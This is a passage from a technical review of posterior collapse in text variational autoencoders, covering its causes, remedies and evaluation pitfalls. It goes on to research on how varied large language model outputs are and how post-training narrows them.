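When the networks learned $\sigma^2$, its value ended up between 1.18 and 1.32 from all four starting points, but the share of collapsed dimensions still ranged from 23% to 74%. The starting point therefore affected how many dimensions collapsed, which is consistent with training getting stuck in local optima. In the model with the best ELBO, almost half of the dimensions had collapsed, so some collapse is harmless when a model has more dimensions than it needs.

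A text decoder outputs token probabilities instead of a value with Gaussian noise, so it has no $\sigma^2$ to set too high. The closest equivalent is probably the randomness of the next token, which can account for variation that $z$ might otherwise explain.

### Two equally good solutions

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, prove that the true posterior equals the prior exactly when $z$ is non-identifiable, meaning that the likelihood of the data is the same for every value of $z$. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is proportional to $p(z)\,p(x \mid z)$, so if $p(x \mid z)$ doesn't depend on $z$, the posterior equals the prior.

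The theorem is close to a restatement of what collapse means. The paper's example is more informative. It uses data from two well-separated clusters and a model that first picks one of two components, then generates a data point with a flexible network. In one solution, each component produces a different cluster. In another, each component produces the whole dataset, so the choice between them makes no difference. Both solutions reach the maximum likelihood, so the likelihood does not favor the one that uses $z$. The first two rows of the "Thank you" table are tied in the same way.

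Wang and colleagues also show that collapse can happen without a variational approximation. They fitted a linear model with a sampling method that approximates the true posterior without forcing it into a simple shape. As they raised the noise in the data, the posterior moved towards the prior, and it had collapsed by the time the noise had a standard deviation of 1.5.

Non-identifiability describes the collapsed state well, but it doesn't explain why training ends there when an equally good solution uses $z$. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the approximate posterior can collapse when the true one has not. Junxian He and colleagues observed this lag in the middle of training, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

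Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, goes further and treats collapse as a form of a problem from psychology. Statisticians have known since the 1920s that test scores can't fully determine a hidden factor such as general intelligence. Peeters concludes that collapse is a property of deep generative models and not of how people train them. This conclusion is too strong, because test scores still give some information about a person's intelligence, whereas an input gives no information about the latent variable when the posterior has collapsed. He et al. also prevented collapse by changing only the training.

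### Attention as a way around z

In an encoder-decoder model, the decoder can also get information from the input without going through $z$. *Variational Attention for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Bahuleyan, Mou and colleagues, 2017) calls this the bypassing phenomenon. The paper's recognition network reads only the input $X$, so $z$ is a noisy summary of $X$. If the decoder also reads $X$ directly, it can learn $p(Y \mid X)$ without $z$, and the KL term can fall to zero without making reconstruction worse.

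They tested this on a model that reproduces its input sentence. In one version, the decoder received only $z$. In the other, its initial state also came directly from the encoder. For "the men are playing musical instruments", the version without this direct connection produced sentences about video games, musicians and women. The version with it repeated the input three times out of four and changed "men are" to "man is" the other time. Over 1,000 new sentences, the direct connection reduced variety but did not eliminate it, as the average entropy of ten sampled outputs was 2.52 without it and 2.01 with it.

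This pilot study used the decoder's initial state, not attention, but attention gives the decoder even fuller access to the input.

Bypassing matters less in a standard CVAE, where the recognition network also reads the target, so $z$ can record which of several good translations a human chose. Attention to the source can't supply that information, but a strong autoregressive decoder can still ignore $z$ and get it from the earlier words of the target. A recognition network that reads only the source can't record the choice, even without attention, as Lachaux and colleagues' source-based domains showed.

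### Which causes are specific to text?

The strong decoder is the cause most closely tied to language models, but its strength comes from autoregressive generation, not from language itself. Demisse's image experiments show this. A standard model kept 339 of its 512 latent dimensions active with a decoder that predicted pixels independently. When Demisse replaced only that decoder with the autoregressive PixelCNN, 134 stayed active.

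Text seems to be an especially hard case. He and colleagues also trained a model with a PixelCNN decoder on images of handwritten characters. With the usual training, its KL term was 1.51, compared with 0.0 on both text datasets. The datasets and networks differ too much for this comparison to show why.

The other causes, including noise in $z$, local optima and tied solutions, also occur in models of data other than text. A recognition network can lag in any variational model, and a decoder can bypass $z$ in any conditional model that gives it direct access to the input.

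These causes are more compatible than the papers' competing claims suggest. A strong autoregressive decoder gains little from using $z$, as the Yahoo and Yelp results show. When the gain is so small, a slow recognition network or a noisy $z$ is enough to prevent the model from learning to use it. A weaker decoder has the same problems, but it gains much more from $z$, so training is more likely to overcome them. On this account, adding $z$ to a large pretrained model should carry a serious risk of collapse, since the decoder is already very good without it.

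### How a non-zero KL can mislead

A KL term of zero is a reliable sign of collapse, but a positive one doesn't prove that $z$ is useful. In a model without a separate input, the average KL splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_Y\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid Y) \,\|\, p(z))\big] = I_q(Y; z) + \mathrm{KL}(q(z) \,\|\, p(z))$$

The mutual information $I_q(Y; z)$ measures how much $z$ reveals about the text. The other part measures how far $q(z)$, the average of the approximate posteriors, is from the prior.

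Suppose the recognition network outputs a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for every text, while the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The KL term is $\frac{1}{2} \times 2^2 = 2$ nats. But $z$ has the same distribution for every text, so the mutual information between $z$ and the text is zero.

Another common measure is the number of active units. Researchers compute the posterior mean of each latent dimension for every text, and count the dimension as active if the variance of those means is above 0.01. In the example, the variance is zero, so the dimension is correctly counted as inactive.

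He and colleagues report all three measures for their Yahoo models, which had 32 latent dimensions. Two of the models used a smaller weight on the KL term:

| Training | Cost | KL | Mutual information | Active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 329.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Extra recognition updates | 328.2 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| KL term multiplied by 0.6 | 328.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| KL term multiplied by 0.2 | 332.2 | 19.1 | 3.3 | 20.4 |

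The model in the last row had by far the highest KL, but its mutual information was only slightly higher than that of the model with extra recognition updates. Most of its KL apparently came from values of $z$ that are rare under the prior. This mismatch between training and generation helps to explain why it fitted new text worst.

However, the mutual information estimates may be too low. On the handwritten characters, the estimates for four models were all about 3.9, although their KL terms ranged from 10 to 70. This suggests that the estimates had reached an upper limit.

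The count of active units can overstate how much the latent variable is used, because its threshold is low. On Yelp, the model with a KL weight of 0.6 had an average of 3.8 active units but a mutual information of only 0.1. A dimension whose means have a standard deviation of 0.15 counts as active, but if its noise has a standard deviation of 1, it carries only about 0.01 nats of information.

In a conditional model, $z$ may also carry information about the input instead of the choice among outputs. Bahuleyan and colleagues' recognition network reads only the input $X$, and their prior is fixed, so a positive KL may simply mean that $z$ describes $X$.

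All three measures also depend on the recognition network, which plays no part in generation. A good fit to the data doesn't show that the model uses $z$ either. Demisse's two PixelCNN models scored 3.518 and 3.494 bits per dimension, where lower is better, although 378 of 512 latent dimensions had collapsed in the first and none in the second. The second score may be too low, because λ-VAE computes the KL term for a noisier $z$ than the decoder receives. The most direct check is still to redraw $z$ under greedy decoding.

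## How can the latent variable be kept in use, and what goes wrong when it is?

With a strong autoregressive decoder, a model that uses $z$ and one that ignores it can reach almost the same loss. Some remedies for posterior collapse change the objective or the model so that ignoring $z$ gives a worse loss. Others keep the same optimum and change only the path training takes towards it. These keep the original ELBO, but they can't increase how much using $z$ improves it.

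### Changing the weight of the KL term

The simplest remedy is to multiply the KL term in the loss by a weight $\beta$. In KL annealing, which Bowman and colleagues used, $\beta$ starts at 0 and rises to 1 early in training. Fu, Li and colleagues (2019) explain in *Cyclical Annealing Schedule* that this should help because a $\beta$ near 0 gives the recognition network time to store something useful in $z$ before the decoder learns to do without it. Since $\beta$ ends at 1, annealing changes the course of training but not the final objective.

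The model can still collapse later, so Fu and colleagues repeat the process. They divide $T$ training steps into $M$ cycles and raise $\beta$ during a fraction $R$ of each one:

$$\beta_t = \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{R}\right), \qquad \tau = \frac{(t-1) \bmod (T/M)}{T/M}$$

With $M = 4$, $R = 0.5$ and 40,000 steps, $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1 over 5,000 steps, stays at 1 for another 5,000 and then drops back to 0. Each new cycle starts with a $z$ that already contains some information.

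On phone conversations, cyclical annealing raised the KL of Zhao and colleagues' CVAE to 4.10, from 0.27 with ordinary annealing. BLEU-4 precision rose from 0.185 to 0.234, and recall from 0.122 to 0.220. After a remark about public universities, the model with ordinary annealing gave only "i'm not sure" and "and i'm not sure" in five attempts. With cyclical annealing, its replies included "yes", "oh really" and some longer statements. The effect was smaller on news text, where perplexity fell from 108.1 to 107.3. The method adds almost no computation.

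Keeping $\beta$ below 1 permanently does change the optimum. The KL term includes both the mutual information $I$ and the mismatch with the prior, and the reconstruction loss can't be lower than $H - I$, where $H$ is the entropy of the text, so

$$\text{loss} \ge H - (1-\beta)\,I + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z))$$

At $\beta = 1$ the mutual information drops out of the bound. At $\beta = 0.5$, each nat of information lowers the bound by half a nat, but the penalty for the mismatch is also halved. When Fu and colleagues stopped raising $\beta$ at 0.5, the KL on news text reached 9.6 but perplexity worsened to 132.6.

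Another option is to add a mutual-information term $\alpha I$ to the ELBO. Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(Y \mid z)] - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid Y)\,\|\,p(z))] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z))$$

One way to keep the latent variable in use is to lower the weight on the usual KL term and add a separate penalty for the mismatch between the prior and the distribution of latent codes over the whole dataset. InfoVAE does this, estimating the penalty from samples. *Effective Estimation of Deep Generative Language Models* (Pelsmaeker and Aziz, 2019) found that InfoVAE performed poorly without careful tuning.

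### Free bits

The free-bits method lets $z$ carry $r$ nats without a penalty:

$$\text{loss} = \text{reconstruction loss} + \max(r, \mathrm{KL})$$

The table applies this to the "Thank you" example, where a coin flip $z$ determines which of two German phrases is used. The middle row is the earlier case of mismatched networks (90% against 99%).

| Use of z | Reconstruction | KL | Loss, r = 0 | Loss, r = 0.3 | Loss, r = 0.693 |
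|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.993 | 1.386 |
| Imperfect | 0.470 | 0.368 | 0.838 | 0.838 | 1.163 |
| Perfect | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The column for $r = 0$ is the ordinary ELBO, under which ignoring $z$ and using it perfectly score the same. At $r = 0.3$, even imperfect use scores better than ignoring $z$. Free bits therefore change the optimum, and in this case they also remove the stretch of worse scores between ignoring $z$ and using it perfectly.

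The drawback is that the gradient jumps at $r$, because the KL term has no effect below $r$ and its full effect just above. Pelsmaeker and Aziz instead add $u(r - \mathrm{KL})$ to the ordinary loss, a method they call the minimum desired rate. The multiplier $u$ grows while the KL is below the target $r$ and shrinks when it is above. This gave about the same perplexity as free bits but brought the KL closer to the target, especially when the target was high.

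A model can also use distributions that make a KL of zero impossible. A single Gaussian posterior can't match a prior with several peaks, such as the mixture prior in Le and colleagues' VMED. Suppose the prior has two equal, well-separated peaks. A posterior that stays on the same peak for every text has a KL of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and carries no information. One that uses each peak for half of the texts carries 0.69 nats of information without raising the KL. The decoder may still not use that information. Pelsmaeker and Aziz found that, with a target KL of 5, a mixture prior raised the number of active units from 13 to 32 but left perplexity almost unchanged (81.4, against 81.5).

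### Making the decoder need z

Word dropout hides some earlier words from the decoder. If the dropout rate falls to zero by the end of training, it changes only the optimization path.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Variational Autoencoders for Text Modeling using Dilated Convolutions*, limited the decoder permanently. Their convolutional decoder reads a fixed window of earlier tokens, and skipping over tokens in the higher layers widens the window. They trained it on texts from Yahoo, with these losses in nats per text:

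| Decoder | Loss without z | Loss with z | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window of 15 | 345.3 | 337.8 | 13.3 |
| Window of 63 | 338.3 | 336.2 | 11.8 |
| Window of 125 | 335.4 | 333.9 | 6.7 |
| Window of 187 | 336.5 | 336.5 | 0.7 |
| Recurrent network | 334.9 | 342.1 | 0.0 |

The weakest decoder gained the most from $z$, but it still did worse than a recurrent network without $z$. A window of 125 words was the best compromise, and pretraining the encoder there lowered the loss further, to 332.1. Context can't be the whole explanation, because a 125-word window already covers the average text of 78 words. The decoders with wider windows were also deeper.

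The bag-of-words loss leaves the decoder alone and adds a second prediction task. A small network must predict the words of the output from $z$ and the input, without their order and without seeing any earlier words:

$$\text{extra loss} = -\mathbb{E}_q\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_{\text{bag}}(y_t \mid X, z)\right]$$

In the "Thank you" example, this network gives each of the four German words a probability of 1/4 without $z$, for a loss of 2.77. If $z$ identifies the phrase, the network gives each of the phrase's two words a probability of 1/2, and the loss is 1.39. This reduction of 1.39 is twice the KL penalty of 0.69, so the optimum now uses $z$.

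In Fu and colleagues' dialogue test, adding this loss to ordinary annealing raised the KL from 0.27 to 14.06. This put more information in $z$ than cyclical annealing did, with its KL of 4.10, but the replies were slightly less like the references. BLEU-4 precision and recall were 0.211 and 0.210, both slightly below the scores for cyclical annealing.

### Better inference

The extra recognition network updates used by He and colleagues change only the path of training, since the networks and the ELBO stay the same. Pelsmaeker and Aziz report that these updates make training about four times slower. Semi-amortized inference refines the approximate posterior for each text separately before using it to train the decoder. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, this took 472 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 for ordinary training. The best perplexity for semi-amortized inference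 with ordinary annealing was 107.6, no better than the 107.3 from cyclical annealing alone.

Demisse changes the noise in $z$. The decoder receives $\mu + \sigma^\lambda \epsilon$ with $\lambda > 1$, while the KL term still uses $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0.5$, $\lambda = 2$ and $\mu = 0$, the KL term is 0.32, but the actual KL of $z$ is 0.92. This mismatch changes the optimum, and the objective is no longer a valid ELBO. On handwritten digits, the number of collapsed dimensions fell from 16 to 1, but Demisse did not test the method on text.

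### Changing the architecture

To stop attention from bypassing $z$, Bahuleyan and colleagues draw the attention vector for each word from a Gaussian centred on its usual value. Another KL term stops the Gaussian from shrinking to a point. On question generation, distinct-2 rose from 0.176 to 0.228, while BLEU-4 fell only from 5.08 to 4.96 and human fluency ratings did not change significantly. On film dialogue, distinct-2 rose only from 0.450 to 0.467, perhaps because attention matters less when the reply doesn't follow the message closely.

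*Fuse It More Deeply!*, by Hu, Yi and colleagues, introduces DELLA for Transformers. DELLA draws a separate latent variable for each layer, conditioned on those of the lower layers, and multiplies it into that layer's attention values. On Yelp reviews, without any other remedy, DELLA had a KL of 9.4, compared with 0.0 to 0.5 for three common ways of feeding a single $z$ to the same pretrained GPT-2.

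With annealing, DELLA's KL was 28.1 when it wrote stories from a prompt but only 0.9 when it summarized news articles, where the source determines most of the output. Human raters found its stories more novel than those of GPT-2 without $z$ (2.89 against 2.50 out of 5), although its stories had slightly higher self-BLEU, which means they varied less.

DELLA's gains in fit are suspiciously large. On Yelp, its reconstruction loss was about 112 nats lower than that of a model with a single $z$, but its KL was only 25 nats higher. If the earlier decoder had already fitted the text well, $z$ could reduce the reconstruction loss by no more than the information it carries. Most of the gain must therefore come from something else, such as a better decoder or a flaw in the evaluation.

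### A direct comparison

Pelsmaeker and Aziz compared the main remedies on the same news text and tuned each over 25 training runs. The accuracy gap is the difference in next-word accuracy, in percentage points, between a decoder that receives $z$ from the approximate posterior and one that receives it from the prior. A gap of zero means the information in $z$ makes no difference to that accuracy.

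| Method | KL | Perplexity | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No latent variable | – | 107.1 | – |
| Standard ELBO | 0.0 | 105.7 | 0.0 |
| KL annealing | 3.3 | 103.7 | 6.0 |
| Word dropout, phased out | 0.0 | 102.5 | 0.0 |
| Free bits | 5.0 | 101.9 | 5.8 |
| Minimum desired rate | 5.0 | 102.1 | 6.2 |
| KL weight of 0.66 | 5.3 | 101.7 | 6.1 |
| InfoVAE | 4.3 | 100.8 | 5.2 |

Several methods kept $z$ in use about equally well. Free bits, the minimum desired rate and the fixed KL weight reached nearly the same perplexity, and InfoVAE's was about one point lower. Word dropout improved perplexity by 4.6 points over the model without a latent variable, even though $z$ carried no information. Much of the other methods' improvement may also come from regularization rather than from $z$.

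This comparison did not include extra recognition updates, but on Yahoo they gave a lower loss (326.7) than the minimum desired rate (328.1) or a model with no latent variable (328.0). Pelsmaeker and Aziz still recommend the minimum desired rate because it is fast and has only one setting to choose.

### When z stores the opening words

A remedy can make the model store information in $z$ without making it store the right kind. Bosc and Vincent (2020), in *Do sequence-to-sequence VAEs learn global features of sentences?*, tested this by comparing the loss at each word position with that of a language model without $z$. The loss fell mostly on the first few words and near the end, where knowing the length helps. With 8 free nats, it fell by about half at those positions. If $z$ held the topic, it should lower the loss throughout the sentence.

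They suggest that early training is the cause. The first words are the hardest to predict because they have little or no context, so they contribute a large share of the gradient. A $z$ that stores them gives varied outputs under greedy decoding, but sampling the first words and continuing greedily would have much the same effect.

In one of their fixes, they first train the encoder with a decoder that ignores word order and predicts the same word distribution at every position. They then freeze the encoder and train an ordinary decoder. The table compares this with pretraining the same encoder as an ordinary autoencoder. "Same label" is the score of a classifier that checks whether the reconstruction keeps the topic or sentiment of the original.

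| Data | First word recovered (%) | Same label | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 31.7 → 13.9 | 79.5 → 82.0 | 34.7 → 36.0 |
| Amazon | 41.7 → 22.1 | 30.8 → 34.1 | 44.4 → 45.4 |
| Yahoo | 58.7 → 37.7 | 22.9 → 27.1 | 48.6 → 50.0 |
| Yelp | 52.4 → 32.0 | 81.3 → 80.9 | 31.8 → 33.1 |

The model copied fewer first words and mostly kept the topic better, but its perplexity was about one point higher. The label score alone would not have revealed the problem on Yelp, where a classifier given only the first three words does 85% as well as one given the whole review, compared with 30% on Yahoo.

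Tests on $z$ also need to use the noisy sample that the decoder receives. In one nearly collapsed Yelp model, a classifier recovered sentiment from the posterior mean with a score of 81.5%, but did no better than chance from samples of $z$.

A latent variable could also store only which words occur. *Spherical Latent Spaces for Stable Variational Autoencoders* (2018) tests this by training one network to predict the latent code from the bag of words and another to do the reverse. For its model, which places $z$ on a sphere, the code predicted the words better than the words predicted the code, so the code contained information beyond which words occur.

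### When z stores too much

If the training loss penalizes information in $z$ lightly enough, the recognition network can store most of the target output there, and the decoder learns to copy it out. At generation time, $z$ comes from the prior instead and may not encode any text. Fleuret's model failed in this way when its allowance was large enough for $z$ to hold the whole line.

Prokhorov, Shareghi and colleagues (2019) show the change happening gradually in *On the Importance of the Kullback-Leibler Divergence Term in Variational Autoencoders*. They penalized the distance between the KL and a chosen target, which kept the KL within 1 nat of that target. The negative ELBO below is the sum of their reconstruction loss and KL, and BLEU-4 measures how closely the model reproduces a sentence from that sentence's own code.

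| Data | Target KL | Reconstruction loss | Negative ELBO | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's books | 3 | 62 | 65 | 1.6 |
| Children's books | 15 | 53 | 68 | 4.6 |
| Children's books | 100 | 32 | 131 | 16.1 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 81 | 84 | 1.3 |
| Wikipedia | 15 | 70 | 85 | 3.4 |
| Wikipedia | 100 | 17 | 117 | 24.2 |

Reconstruction improved steadily as the target rose, but new sentences decoded from the prior did not. On children's books with a target of 3, greedy decoding gave readable sentences, though different values of $z$ sometimes gave the same sentence, such as "and what is the matter with you?" With a target of 100, the sentences all differed, but many were nonsense, such as "one day, to the green forest now and a long time ago, sighed."

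Good reconstructions are therefore weak evidence of good generation. A better test is to decode samples from the posterior and from the prior with the same decoding rule. If only the outputs from the prior are bad, the decoder can use codes from the posterior, but the prior doesn't produce usable ones.

### When the prior misses the trained region

In the simplest case, there are two texts and $z$ is a single number. Suppose the posterior means are −1 and 1, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the prior is a standard normal. Only 29% of draws from the prior fall within three posterior standard deviations of either mean. The other 71% fall where the decoder has hardly been trained. If ten independent dimensions all had this pattern, about four draws in a million would fall in the trained region on every dimension.

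The KL is 2.31 nats here, of which 0.69 is information about which text was encoded and 1.61 is mismatch with the prior. Raising the standard deviation to 0.5 lowers the KL to 0.82 and covers 99% of the prior's draws. But about 2% of the codes then fall on the wrong side of zero, so the code doesn't always identify the text the decoder should write.

Fu and colleagues saw such gaps between the clusters of codes in a two-dimensional model of ten short sequences. The gaps appeared while $\beta$ was below 1 and shrank when training continued at $\beta = 1$.

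Prokhorov and colleagues tested for the mismatch by pooling posterior samples from many texts and comparing their mean and covariance with the prior's. On children's books, the log determinant of the covariance fell from −0.4 at a target KL of 3 to −43.8 at a target of 100, which in 64 dimensions is equivalent to halving the variance in each one. This test can detect a shift or shrinkage but can miss holes. In the two-text example, the codes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.01, almost the same as the prior, even though most draws from the prior miss them.

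### When replies vary but drift off topic

In a CVAE, a draw of $z$ also has to suit the input. During training, $z$ comes from a real reply to the message, so the decoder never receives a $z$ that contradicts the message. At generation time, if the prior is too broad, a "football" value might be drawn after a question about a doctor's appointment. The decoder then has to ignore either $z$ or the message, or mix the two. Le and colleagues reported that their CVAE's replies were often out of context, which fits this explanation.

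Noise in the attention vector can have a similar effect. In an example from Bahuleyan and colleagues, the passage describes people leaving the city of Mianyang because a dam might burst. With ordinary attention, the model generated three questions about how many people were evacuated from "the mianyang basin". With random attention, it generated questions about "the dam", "fort in the dam" and "the tunnel", but the passage mentions no fort or tunnel. Distinct-n counts these inventions as variety, and a fluency rating doesn't penalize them.

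Human ratings of relevance can detect off-topic outputs but don't show that $z$ caused them. In Hu and colleagues' story experiment, one single-$z$ model generated a story unrelated to its prompt, although its average KL on that task was only 0.07. If the same decoder stays on topic when $z$ comes from the recognition network, or when $z$ is fixed at the prior mean, the random draws of $z$ are a more likely cause.

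### Why a good ELBO does not settle it

The information in $z$ lies between two quantities that training can measure:

$$H - \text{reconstruction loss} \;\le\; I \;\le\; \text{average KL}$$

Using $z$ to improve reconstruction requires a higher KL, which allows more mismatch with the prior. Pelsmaeker and Aziz tried KL targets from 5 to 50 nats and found that perplexity worsened quickly above 20, both with mixture priors and with a single Gaussian.

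The ELBO reflects extreme cases, such as the target of 100 in Prokhorov and colleagues' experiments, but it is much less useful for choosing among moderate targets. On Wikipedia, targets of 3 and 15 gave almost the same negative ELBO (84 and 85), although the model with the target of 15 stored far more in $z$. The ELBO also doesn't distinguish a $z$ that holds the topic from one that holds the first few words, if both save the same number of nats.

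A model with a good ELBO can still generate bad samples. Suppose half of all draws from the prior lead to a good text and the other half lead to nonsense. The probability of each real text is then at least half of what it would be if every draw were good, so the log-likelihood falls by at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats per text. On Yahoo, where the total loss is about 328 nats, some of the remedies differ by more than this. Even if nine draws in ten led to nonsense, the loss would rise by at most about 2.3 nats. A user would notice the nonsense at once, so choosing a model requires decoding draws from the prior and scoring the outputs separately for quality and variety.

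## Do large language models still give too narrow a range of outputs?

Most large language models are decoder-only: a single network reads the prompt and continues it token by token. They have no latent variable, so, as in an early neural chatbot, the same text always gives the same next-token probabilities. But chat systems normally sample their replies. If their outputs are still narrow, mode-seeking decoding, the main cause of the bland replies of 2016, can't be the whole explanation, and the probabilities themselves would have to be concentrated on too few replies.

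Replies sampled from large language models often resemble one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models. Each model answered each request 50 times, with nucleus sampling at a temperature of 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself", though models from one company may share training data.

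### How similar is too similar?

As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues give the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. This baseline is very low, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and some vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter baseline of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Part of the effect therefore remains, but it is much smaller than the first baseline suggests.

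Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what time was compared to in 750 metaphors from 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. Jiang and colleagues had described two groups of metaphors, rivers and weavers, but in the answers from 43 of their models, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%, which makes the answers seem more concentrated than that description suggested. However, time was one of the least varied of 12 topics, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Without human answers to the same request, it is hard to say whether 80% is too high.

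*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compares stories by ten models with human stories written for the same 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum. A judge read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative. When the first story came from one of the larger models, another story by the same model was usually picked in 80% to 90% of its comparisons. When the first story was human, another human story was picked in only 30.8%. Most of the judging was done by an automatic method that agreed with human annotators 82% of the time.

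Those two figures are not quite comparable, because the human stories came from different people, and one person writing twice might also repeat themselves. Comparisons between different models avoid this problem. Human annotators judged one model's story closer to a second model's than to a human's 91% of the time. They judged a human's story closer to a model's than to another person's 73% of the time, though this figure comes from only 11 sets of stories. The models seem to repeatedly write stories near the middle of the human range.

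Language models also tend towards the most common choice when they write teaching materials. According to *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, about 49% of the maths problems that people wrote asked students to compute something, compared with 81% of those written by six language models. Problems that ask students to analyse someone else's reasoning were uncommon in the human-written set and almost absent from the models' set. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found that similar answers are common across languages, and that the gap between models and people depends more on how well a model handles a language than on the language's grammar.

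### Similar things in different words

Embeddings mostly capture topic and general meaning, so they can make two texts look more alike than a reader would find them. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures, each expressed as a distance. They scored how similar different models are with

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

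Here $D_{\text{intra}}$ is the average distance between answers from the same model to the same prompt, $D_{\text{inter}}$ is the distance between answers from different models to the same prompt, and $D_{\text{random}}$ is the distance between random answers from the whole collection. If $N$ is 1, answers from different models differ no more than answers from the same model, and if $N$ is 0, they differ as much as random answers do.

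| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pair | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Best match for each sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Shared n-grams (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Type of opening phrase | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

The models mostly express similar content in different words, and each opens answers in its own way. Whole-answer embeddings gave the highest $N$ of all 25 measures. However, they correlated less well with human ratings of similar meaning than sentence matching did (rank correlations of 0.42 and 0.61), and they barely correlated with ratings of similar form.

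Qiu and colleagues then compared releases from 2024 to 2026 in five families of open models. The embedding distance between models fell by 10%, which suggests that the families are converging. But the sentence-level distance rose by 9.6%, and the models moved further apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. The models also differed in size and architecture from year to year, so the cause is unclear.

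This is good evidence against the idea that all models are becoming alike. But newer models tend to give more similar answers when someone asks the same model a question several times. The distance between answers from a single model fell on 17 of the 22 measures that changed.

### Are base models already too narrow?

Wu and Farnia compared the outputs of three families of base models, which have been pre-trained but not post-trained, with the models' own training text. They measured diversity as the effective number of distinguishable outputs. Under plain sampling, this number was 12% lower than in the training text for OLMo and 8% lower for both Pythia (242 against 263) and GPT-Neo (239 against 260). Nucleus sampling widened the gaps to between 12% and 15%.

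The result is consistent across models, but the continuations were only a few tokens long, so it is weak evidence of whether a model can produce different plots for a story. It also conflicts with some older results on longer texts. Holtzman and colleagues found that plain samples from GPT-2 were slightly more varied than human writing. Ott and colleagues found the same for sampled translations, where some of the extra variety came from mistakes. Base models may lose a little variety, but the loss is small compared with the loss from later training.

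### What post-training removes

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains it on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers, such as correct solutions to maths problems.

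Three versions of Olmo 3 start from the same base model. Think learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned version of Think and learned from a broader mixture of sources. RL-Zero skipped the first two training stages and went straight to reinforcement learning. The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured variety as the average embedding distance between the answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

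| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Post-training removed about two thirds of the variety in both ordinary versions. Which stage removed the most depended on the data. Think lost most of its variety as soon as it was trained to imitate only two teachers, while Instruct's broader data restored some variety before DPO removed it again. Because Instruct started from a copy of Think, comparing the two versions does not isolate the effect of the data.

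Post-training reduced variety in meaning but not in wording. When Think wrote stories, the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a length-adjusted version of distinct-n rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Someone who measured only distinct-n would have concluded that post-training made the stories more varied.

All the samples used a temperature of 0.6, although Olmo's developers recommend 1 for the base model. At 1, the base model's outputs would probably have been even more varied, and the loss of variety larger.

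### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer right ones?

Losing variety is an improvement if the missing outputs were wrong. To separate this from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured the average distance among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones. Suppose post-training lowers the distance from 0.30 to 0.12 among all answers, and from 0.20 to 0.10 among correct ones. The falls are 0.18 and 0.10, so about 56% of the loss is real narrowing and the rest comes from removing mistakes.

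| Task | Share of the loss that is real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Maths problems (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

On HumanEval, then, the lost variety was almost entirely in programs that didn't work. RL-Zero kept most of its variety but solved only 50% to 61% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

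Real narrowing is also a disadvantage, even in maths, where people often sample several solutions and take the most common answer. Two versions of the model had the same accuracy on algebra problems (about 49%), but one had twice as much variety among its correct solutions. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the more varied version's accuracy by 15 percentage points and the other's by 7.

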